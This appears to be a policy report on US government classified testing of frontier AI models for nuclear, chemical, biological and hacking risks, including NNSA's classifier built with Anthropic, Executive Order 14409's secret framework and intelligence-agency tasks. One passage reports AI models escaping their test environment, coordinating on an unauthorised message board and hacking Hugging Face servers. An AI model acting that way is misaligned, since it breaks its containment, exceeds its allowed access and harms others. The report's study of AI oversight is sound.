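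NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, whose staff built the classifier from it. To test the classifier, they took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through it. They sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Both sides repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

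The artificial prompts let NNSA and Anthropic work together without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic handing over its customers' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Every error was a missed weapons query, so 3.8% of all the prompts must equal 5.2% of the weapons queries, which means about 73% of the prompts concerned weapons. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 weapons queries and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the weapons queries.

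Real use is very different, since Anthropic itself describes nuclear conversations as rare. Also, 80 harmless prompts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a one in ten chance of flagging none of the 80. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Out of a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so a person or another system would have to check the flags.

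Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing current events. The company's system then reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, and someone trying to hide a real purpose would be harder to spot.

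### Whether the classifier was needed

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

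Her objection is strong if leaked secrets are the only danger, but weaker if a capable model can organise or extend published science in ways that help a weapons programme. NNSA's tests were meant to find out whether a model can do this, but the agency has not published the results, so outsiders cannot settle the argument. The classifier may be a response to a serious result or a precaution against future models.

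The WIRED article raised a different doubt, noting that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot. That is a good reason not to expect AI to create a series of new nuclear powers, but a weaker reason to stop testing. A government with a weapons programme might still use a model to save time, and the consequences of being wrong would be enormous.

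### Other companies and what stays secret

Anthropic offered its method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies. The forum's group on AI and nuclear risk works with specialists in nuclear security and disarmament. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publishing on the subject can spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, so the group releases material only after expert review. Adoption of the method is voluntary, and Anthropic's classifier remains the best-documented example.

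The national laboratories have worked with other developers too, but the public projects are mostly about using AI. In July 2026, ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI were assessing how well AI agents could help draft environmental reviews. The report was in a notice beside an article by Collins (2025), *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. The laboratories' supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which runs fellowships that place technical experts in government.

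A laboratory that already runs a company's model on a classified computer has dealt with much of the transfer problem. But a licence to use a model for research may not allow staff to remove its safeguards or retrain it to test for dangerous abilities. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* raises another difficulty. The Trump administration has pushed the laboratories to collaborate with AI companies, which ties those companies to institutions at the centre of the US nuclear deterrent and means that scientists might be testing a partner's products.

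The public cannot see most of the work Biden ordered from the Energy Department, including which models NNSA has tested besides Claude, how they scored, and whether it ever finished an evaluation within 30 days. Because NNSA was already testing Claude, the department probably met the April 2025 deadline in substance. It is less clear whether the president received the first yearly assessment, due that July, or if the department recommended any correction. The cost of the tests is also hard to determine.

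Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon adds uncertainty unrelated to classification. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (FedScoop, September 2026) reported conflicting statements from the administration. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Emil Michael of the Pentagon said the company was still a designated supply-chain risk. NNSA belongs to neither department, and it is unclear whether its tests of Claude continued during the dispute. A company in Anthropic's position could reasonably have hesitated before sending the government another unreleased model.

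### Chemical and biological risks without a lead agency

The government has no body of chemical or biological secrets comparable to its restricted data on nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is in journals, universities and drug companies, and information on particular threats is spread among the defence, health and intelligence agencies. AISI could therefore do useful tests without classified information, as it did with Claude in 2024. Classified tests would have added what the government knows about real weapons programmes and about what stopped people from carrying out attacks.

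The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had already finished a report on AI and chemical and biological threats in April 2024, although the department published it only later. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* summarises the report's findings that AI companies had "inconsistent access" to experts on these threats and that no overall legal framework covered oversight of AI research. The office wanted agencies to agree on what information should be classified. It also proposed a standard set of test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and threat training for evaluators who passed background checks or held clearances.

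Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that the leading companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". Six months after her office finished its report, Biden told her department to advise on classified tests but did not put it in charge of them.

President Biden told the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to write a roadmap for classified tests of AI models by 22 May 2025, in consultation with the Defense Department, and then share it with the national security adviser. The roadmap had to cover how many tests to run, which to run first, how to protect sensitive information, and how to keep the testing going. By 21 July 2025, the Energy Department had to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to carry out the tests.

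The planners also had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development". The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so secretly testing an AI model for nuclear risks raises few questions about its intentions. But treaties ban the development of chemical and biological weapons altogether. If a foreign government learned that American officials were asking AI models for help with such weapons in a closed facility, it could suspect a secret weapons programme, or claim to, and might use that as an excuse to start its own.

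Biden did not specify the safeguards. Sensible safeguards might include legal review before each test, a ban on making any of the substances discussed, and an announcement that the programme exists. Secrecy weakens all of these to some extent, since a foreign government cannot easily confirm what happens in a classified facility. In 2024 the British institute revealed that it had tested models on biology but chose not to publish the results, which is one workable compromise.

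Neither the roadmap nor the pilot appears to have been announced. The roadmap may exist, because Biden never required the agencies to publish it. Some of the work might also have continued through TRAINS, the joint taskforce, which included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. But the roadmap was due only 12 days before Lutnick renamed AISI and rewrote its duties, and no agency was responsible for making sure the other two did their part of the work.

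### The end of the Homeland Security office

Congress later broke up the office that had written the 2024 report. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* shows that the office had a budget of about $409 million in financial year 2025. The 2026 spending law, which took effect on 30 April 2026, divided the office's work and about $370 million among other parts of the department. The department's top management received $57 million for risk analysis, detection planning and monitoring biological threats. Its science directorate took over research, and most of the rest went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster response.

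*DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that a civil service coordinator would oversee what remained of the office. An assistant secretary had run the office, and in the blog's opinion that title had given it some weight. A coordinator may know as much about chemical weapons but will find it harder to get another department's attention.

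In *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, the office's head from 2023 to 2025 argued that it was the federal body best equipped to prevent an attack such as a drone swarm spraying a chemical agent over a stadium. A former head is obviously attached to the office, and the article was mainly about detecting and stopping attacks. The loss for AI testing is narrower. The experts may still work for the department, but companies and testing agencies no longer have a single office to consult.

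NSM-25 was still in force when Congress did this, so for five more weeks Homeland Security had to advise on classified tests without a dedicated office to do it. Trump's budget request for 2027 would put the strategy, risk and threat analysis staff into a new office at CISA. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year.

### Who holds the jobs now

Trump's orders of June 2026 did not publicly reassign this work. Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking and, as Horizon points out, gives the Energy Department no tasks. NSPM-11 gives the department several tasks, but they concern computing, data and the use of AI.

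| Job | Under NSM-25 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly through NNSA | No public presidential order assigns them. NNSA still has the expertise, and the 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that Commerce's testing unit lead |
| Yearly nuclear assessment | Energy | No known requirement |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to plan them, with no lead | No named agency, though CAISSI's agreements with developers allow for classified testing |
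| Facilities for those tests | Energy, through a pilot project | No known order to build them |
| Advice on chemical and biological threats | Homeland Security | Divided among parts of the department |

CAISI has the clearest role in unclassified work on these risks, including the DualChem benchmark with Scale, which FedScoop says is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. But the administration has at times considered having other agencies handle these risks. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could evaluate the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of AI. Horizon thinks the national laboratories could take over some of CAISI's evaluations if the centre shrinks, since they have many scientists, secure facilities and experience of testing.

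The Energy Department's main AI project is now the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Collins says it aims to speed up scientific research by combining the laboratories' data, supercomputers and expertise, using AI models trained for science and robotic laboratories that run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges for the mission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said the mission would turn "science and innovation into security".

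NNSA (2026) gave an example that June, announcing Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its staff designed with the help of AI, built partly by 3D printing, and took from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than usual. Using AI to design a vehicle is very different from checking whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon, though both need scientists with clearances and time on secure computers. The Department of Energy has had both kinds of work since the start. In its response to NSM-25, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the department spoke of reducing AI's risks, and Jennifer Granholm, then its secretary, promised to "harness frontier AI". Since 2025 most of its public announcements have been about using AI.

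Genesis could also create models that need testing. Biden had told agencies to follow AISI's safety guidance, where appropriate and once AISI had published it, when they released models trained largely on biological or chemical data. AISI had produced only drafts by its deadline, so the requirement probably never took effect. Trump cancelled it along with the rest of NSM-25.

### Testing where the secrets are

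The classifier is the best public evidence for leaving nuclear tests with NNSA. NNSA staff turned secret knowledge into a list that engineers without clearances could use, and Anthropic put the result into its product. AISI could not have written that list. NSM-25 was only partly responsible for this work, because NNSA and Anthropic had started it before Biden signed the memorandum.

A good test requires skill with AI models as well as knowledge of weapons. AISI's staff had to work around o1's trouble with its tools, and a weapons scientist without that experience might have concluded that the model knew very little. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre is widely believed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. Biden's order that NNSA coordinate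 closely with AISI therefore had practical value, and NSPM-11 contains nothing to replace it.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard for hacking ability and decide which models meet it. NNSA had a similar position under NSM-25, since it wrote the tests, ran them and helped report on whether its methods were adequate. For hacking, the Federation proposes outside assessors from research centres that work under government contract, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The same arrangement could work for chemical and biological tests, though it would cause some delay and give more people access to sensitive information.

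Putting all the tests in one body would not by itself have given the testers more authority. Transformer notes that nobody in the government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. But for chemical and biological risks, Biden could have put one agency in the lead, either the Energy Department, which had the facilities, or AISI, which had the contacts with companies. That agency would at least have had to explain why a roadmap was missing.

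*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November 2026, would keep the specialist testers but give them a common scale. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could then compare the results of nuclear and biological tests, which NSM-25 did not provide for. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, slightly less than Biden allowed for the chemical and biological roadmap.

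## Classified tests of hacking ability

Biden's memorandum gave the NSA's AI Security Center until 21 February 2025 to develop the ability to run quick, systematic classified tests of whether a model could find, create or worsen hacking threats, according to the copy in the American Presidency Project's archive of presidential documents. The tests had to assess how much a model could speed up cyberattacks if misused. The centre had to coordinate with AISI while developing the tests.

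Speed is a sensible measure because an attack has several stages. The attacker finds a flaw in software, writes code that exploits it, gets into one machine, and then moves through the network to whatever is worth stealing or breaking. A model may be very good at finding flaws but useless for moving through a network. Testers can time skilled people at each stage with and without the model, or let the model work alone. In 2024 AISI tested models working alone on puzzles from public competitions. The NSA could set tasks based on real attacks that are still secret.

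Biden asked much less of the NSA than of the Energy Department. The NSA had to develop the ability to run these tests, but he set no deadline for testing any model and did not require a separate report. AISI was due to receive the results and could summarise them in its own yearly report.

Little is public about what the centre built. NSA specialists helped AISI test OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but that test was unclassified. The lack of public information is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the programme was classified. Trump's June 2026 order is slightly better evidence. It gave the NSA and two other agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified way of scoring models' hacking ability, more than 15 months after the centre's deadline. The NSA may well have had its own tests by then, but the government apparently had not agreed on a scale, or on the score at which a model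 became a special concern.

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The organisations were to use the model to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Brennan Center explains that a company might hesitate over such a model because a hospital or bank could use it to find and repair holes in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to shut down the hospital or freeze payments.

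Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Officials who were worried had some reason to be, because exploiting flaws mostly helps attackers, whereas finding them helps defenders just as much.

Anthropic alone had decided that the model was too dangerous for general release and chosen who could use it in the meantime. NSM-25, which was still in force, gave the government little part in either decision. The NSA could measure a danger and CAISI could warn the developer, but Biden had set no level of hacking ability that required further action. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, another model with strong hacking skills, which added to the concern in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs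 business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

An earlier outline of the order, seen by Nextgov/FCW, asked companies for 90 days of access to a model before its public release. Trump dropped that version about two weeks before the signing. Defense One attributed his decision to industry complaints of overregulation, while the Brennan Center attributed it to his worry about stifling innovation. The Center also cites press reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and withdrew his objections once the review shrank to 30 days.

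Industry's objections seem to have changed little else. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. In one small change, the signed version adds that the Commerce Secretary acts through the director of NIST.

### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 put three officials in charge of the new tests: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary,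 but the order does not mention CAISI.

The benchmark had to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump left that determination to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Neither Commerce nor Treasury is on this shorter list. Read literally, the director's "determination" is the choice of threshold, but Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists take it to include deciding whether each model exceeds it. Their reading is more practical, since Trump named nobody else to make that decision.

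A company developing a model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property apply to the government's access. The company and the government choose the partners together, to strengthen the defences of essential services. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date for it.

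Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. This is narrower than the ban on licensing that Defense One described, because Trump left alone whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

Biden's scheme and Trump's were both in force for three days, until Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June. The NSA's centre was then no longer under orders to run tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's NSPM-11 does name the centre, but for the role of helping companies protect their technology.

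| | NSM-25, October 2024 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the classified tests | NSA AI Security Center, with AISI | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Time to build them | 120 days | 60 days |
| What they measure | How far a misused model could speed up attacks | "Advanced cyber capabilities", against a threshold |
| Who judges the result | Nobody named | The NSA director |
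| What a high score leads to | AISI passes any serious warning to the developer | Up to 30 days of government access, then release to trusted partners |
| Commerce's part | Main contact for developers, runs the unclassified tests and receives the classified results | Consulted, through NIST |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |

The threshold is a fixed standard, which AISI's 2024 tests lacked. As models improve, though, every leading model will exceed it, and the director will then have to either review them all or raise the threshold. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders would not know which the director had chosen.

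### The framework the White House would not publish

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The document is dated 31 July, the day before the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

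Officials presented the framework the next day to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that sources who knew about the meeting disagreed about how useful it was. Some in the industry thought officials had offered little guidance on how the process would work, while others said the framework would develop along with the technology.

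Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on White House meetings who spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in its lawsuit seeking the text, collects those accounts. They describe a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but don't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access, and log every use. These details are less certain than the text of the order because Protect Democracy is a party to the case and relies on unnamed sources.

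Restricting employees' access for a month could slow a company's other work, because developers use their newest models to write code and to help train the next ones. That gives a company some reason to dispute whether its model is covered, and perhaps to apply late.

The framework exempts open-weight models and puts no restrictions on them after release, though officials told the executives that they were considering changing this. The danger alone makes the exemption hard to justify, because a developer cannot recall an open model. The argument for it is practical. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by about half a year, so testing a closed model gives the government some warning of what will soon be free to download. That warning is useful only if it reaches the people who run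 hospitals and power stations in time.

The refusal to publish drew objections from both parties. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, also criticised the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies that knew the rules were the big ones. Defenders of the decision cited national security and the document's changing nature. An official told Axios that the White House was not going to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

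Chilson's distinction is sound. The government could publish how companies apply, how long each step takes, and how officials choose partners, without revealing any test questions or scores.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first release, from the White House science office, ran to 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, found that officials had blacked out nearly all of it. He could learn little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

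On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office sent a final answer on the remaining records, withholding all 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter. The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document afterwards or the official spoke imprecisely.

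### Signs that a model has gone through

The index also contains the best public evidence that the process is in use. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". The messages are dated between 25 June and 17 September. Bot Mutiny's summary does not name any model or company.

The first message predates the framework by five weeks, so the government was choosing partners before it had finished the rules. Two cases fit its date. On 26 June CNBC reported that OpenAI had limited new models to "trusted partners" at the government's request. Around the same time Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5, first to a small group that government agencies had approved. The message could refer to either case or both, since the index may use "covered model" for more than one model.

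In its letter, the government said it withheld the messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that a developer sends in a list of its customers and officials clear some of them. If so, an organisation that buys nothing from the developer has little chance of becoming a partner, however important its systems are. A small water company is more likely to be in that position than a large bank. Trump had wanted CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, which might partly correct this.

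The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does and written in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Publishing them would let a rejected applicant see what it had to change without revealing anything about the models.

### Whether security agencies should lead

One argument for having the NSA run these tests is that it knows more about foreign attackers than a civilian institute can. It can also keep the test questions secret, whereas AISI's 2024 hacking puzzles were public. According to the Brennan Center, the NSA had largely escaped the cuts that hit other agencies, but a political purge of its leadership in 2025 could make the work harder to coordinate.

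Another advantage of the new arrangement is speed. The three agencies finished the framework within 60 days, and the order names one person to decide what counts as dangerous. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access could help the government find flaws and routes to misuse sooner.

These advantages belong mostly to the NSA, and its two partners, CISA and Treasury, lack them. CISA had lost a third of its staff by June. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. Treasury understands threats to banks, but the Center doubts it has the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI.

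Treasury's other new job gives some support to that doubt. Trump told it to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July. According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Protect Democracy cites reporting that raised questions about Treasury's oversight and about funding for the clearinghouse's central technology system. In Treasury's favor, it already deals with banks, which are among the most likely targets of an attack.

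The review's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. Only hacking ability can make a model "covered", so the review would miss a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its voluntary agreements, but no threshold would trigger the 30 days of access.

The benchmark measures a model's ability to hack, but not whether it will attack without being told to. OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

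OpenAI had not yet released these models, so a review shortly before release would have come too late, unless the company had approached the government during development, as the order allows. Biden had left testing for autonomous attacks to AISI, as part of its unclassified tests. Section 3 does not require Trump's agencies to test for them, although the secret benchmark may include them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary scheme will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also points out that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract hackers. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, or if the testers and the developer disagree. The scheme allows the developer to go ahead, but the Center suggests that a company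 that had watched the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might not dare.

Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's work. CAISI could once have published a rough counterpart to the classified results, but officials told it to stop publishing its reports on models. The outside assessors that the Federation proposes could catch badly built tasks and mistaken scores, the most likely errors in a secret test, while cleared officials would still make the final decision. Because the assessors could not tell the public what they found, the procedure and the partner criteria would still be worth publishing.

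Under the order, three departments share the tests, and Commerce has shown that it can act against a model by a route other than the tests. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in the autumn now has to get the departments to agree, a task that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

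## What the intelligence agencies were told to monitor

Section 3.2 of the memorandum concerned foreign governments that might steal from American AI companies or disrupt their supplies. It did not ask the intelligence agencies to monitor the companies themselves. Apart from the NSA's voluntary tests, Biden's public instructions to the agencies had little to do with how dangerous American models were.

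### Priorities, weak points and warnings

The first task was for the National Security Council staff and ODNI to review two documents within 90 days. The President's Intelligence Priorities set out what the president most wants to know. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ODNI manages, turns those priorities into a ranking of subjects and foreign targets for all 18 agencies. The reviewers had to recommend changes that would help the agencies spot foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to related industries such as chip design.

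A ranking matters because the agencies always have more questions than they can answer. A CIA officer can meet only so many sources, and few analysts both read Mandarin and understand chip-making. When two requests compete, the one on the higher-ranked subject usually takes priority. If foreign spying on AI companies moved up the list, the NSA might intercept more of a foreign hacking unit's messages, and CIA officers might ask existing sources which American laboratories interested the sources' governments. The change would not give the agencies new money or legal powers.

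H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the focus on terrorism after the September 2001 attacks had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

According to the White House fact sheet published with the memorandum, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), Biden was making collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority". In section 3.2 of the memorandum's public text, however, he ordered only a review and recommendations, which were not due until after he had left office. He may have raised the priority in the classified annex, or his staff may have been describing the result they expected.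 The priorities framework is classified, so outsiders cannot check.

ODNI's second task was to work with five departments to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain within 180 days, and to list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. A node could be a factory that makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the only supplier of a machine it needs. The agencies then had to take lawful steps to reduce the risks.

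Section 3.2 also required the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or "critical technical artifacts". The White House defined the artifacts as information, such as a model's weights, that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use the model.

The third task, passing threat information to developers, is clearer in the fact sheet than in the memorandum. In the fact sheet, the White House promised AI developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" (counterintelligence means detecting and stopping foreign spies). In Section 3.2 of the memorandum, Biden committed the government only to "appropriate" assistance where necessary. Elsewhere in it, he told the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA's centre to publish unclassified guidance on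 known threats to AI systems, again where appropriate. He set no deadline and put no agency in charge.

That vagueness matters because the most useful warnings are often the hardest to share. If the NSA learns of a planned break-in by reading the hackers' messages, warning the company could reveal to the hackers that their messages are being read. Someone has to decide whether protecting the company is worth the risk of losing the source.

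The memorandum's classified annex covers adversaries' own use of AI, as opposed to their theft of American AI, so the agencies' largest AI assignment may never have been made public.

### What became public in 2025 and 2026

ODNI's annual assessment of threats to the United States covered AI in both editions published while NSM-25 was in force. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the 2025 assessment described China as seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. AI was a major theme of the 2026 edition, announced on 18 March in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that the agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in that edition and noted that armed forces were already using AI in combat.

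These assessments are weak evidence that anyone carried out Section 3.2. China announced its 2030 goal publicly in 2017, so the agencies would probably have reported it without Biden's instructions.

Warnings about copying were more specific. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Done covertly, this can give the developer some of the benefit of an expensive model without stealing its weights. The White House and the leading American companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this.

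Distillation is hard for intelligence agencies to monitor alone because the copier may look like an ordinary paying customer. The developer sees the suspicious traffic first, while an agency may know who is behind it. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, therefore proposes that companies and the national security agencies share intelligence in both directions. In April 2026 the institute's director of AI policy told a House committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceeded its abilities and which, on that view, copies to make up the difference (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*).

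At the July hearing, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued that a Chinese spy would now be looking at "frontier model companies" as well as government secrets. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, agreed that private firms had become a larger target. He also criticised Trump for easing limits on chip exports to China, since buying chips can also help a rival catch up. Defense One noted that the White House had ordered agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework, as it had for quantum computing. Biden had made protecting AI a priority nearly two years earlier.

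In December 2024, Congress gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law through the intelligence provisions of the annual defence act. The centre's duties under the act include guidance on countering attacks against AI systems. In June 2026, Trump cancelled an instruction in a memorandum with a signature, but a president cannot repeal a statute that way.

Meanwhile, the companies have been hiring some of the expertise themselves. In November, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. The head of Strider, a private intelligence firm, says in the article that foreign states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

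A case from the previous month shows why they might want such people. Federal agents arrested a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI and accused him of hiding a recording device in its offices. OpenAI's own security team had found the device, according to *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026). The accusation is unproven, and even if it is true, he may not have been working for a government.

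### A smaller coordinating office

ODNI had about 2,000 employees when Trump returned to office. Tulsi Gabbard, the first confirmed Director of National Intelligence of his second term, had cut the staff to about 1,300 by the time she left in June 2026. Trump then made Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, acting director and asked him to continue the cuts. ODNI lost about 200 people between 1 June and late July, when it was little more than half its earlier size, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

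The effect on AI work is uncertain, because many of those people were on loan from the CIA and other agencies and went back to them, where they may still be collecting intelligence on Chinese AI. But Section 3.2 gave ODNI the coordinating tasks of setting priorities across agencies and combining what six departments and offices knew about the supply chain.

The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, lost about 20 people, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of China. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition against China, had wanted the council to do more on technology. The think tank's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) proposed that the next director have the council produce "net assessments" (comparisons of a rival's strengths with one's own) of key technological trends.

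Some people who wanted a smaller ODNI still disliked how Trump shrank it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, John Sipher, a retired CIA officer who thinks the office should not exist, said shrinking it made sense "but this isn't the way to do it". Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that there were mass firings and called the return of 45 or 50 officers to their own agencies "a step in the right direction". He had proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time staff.

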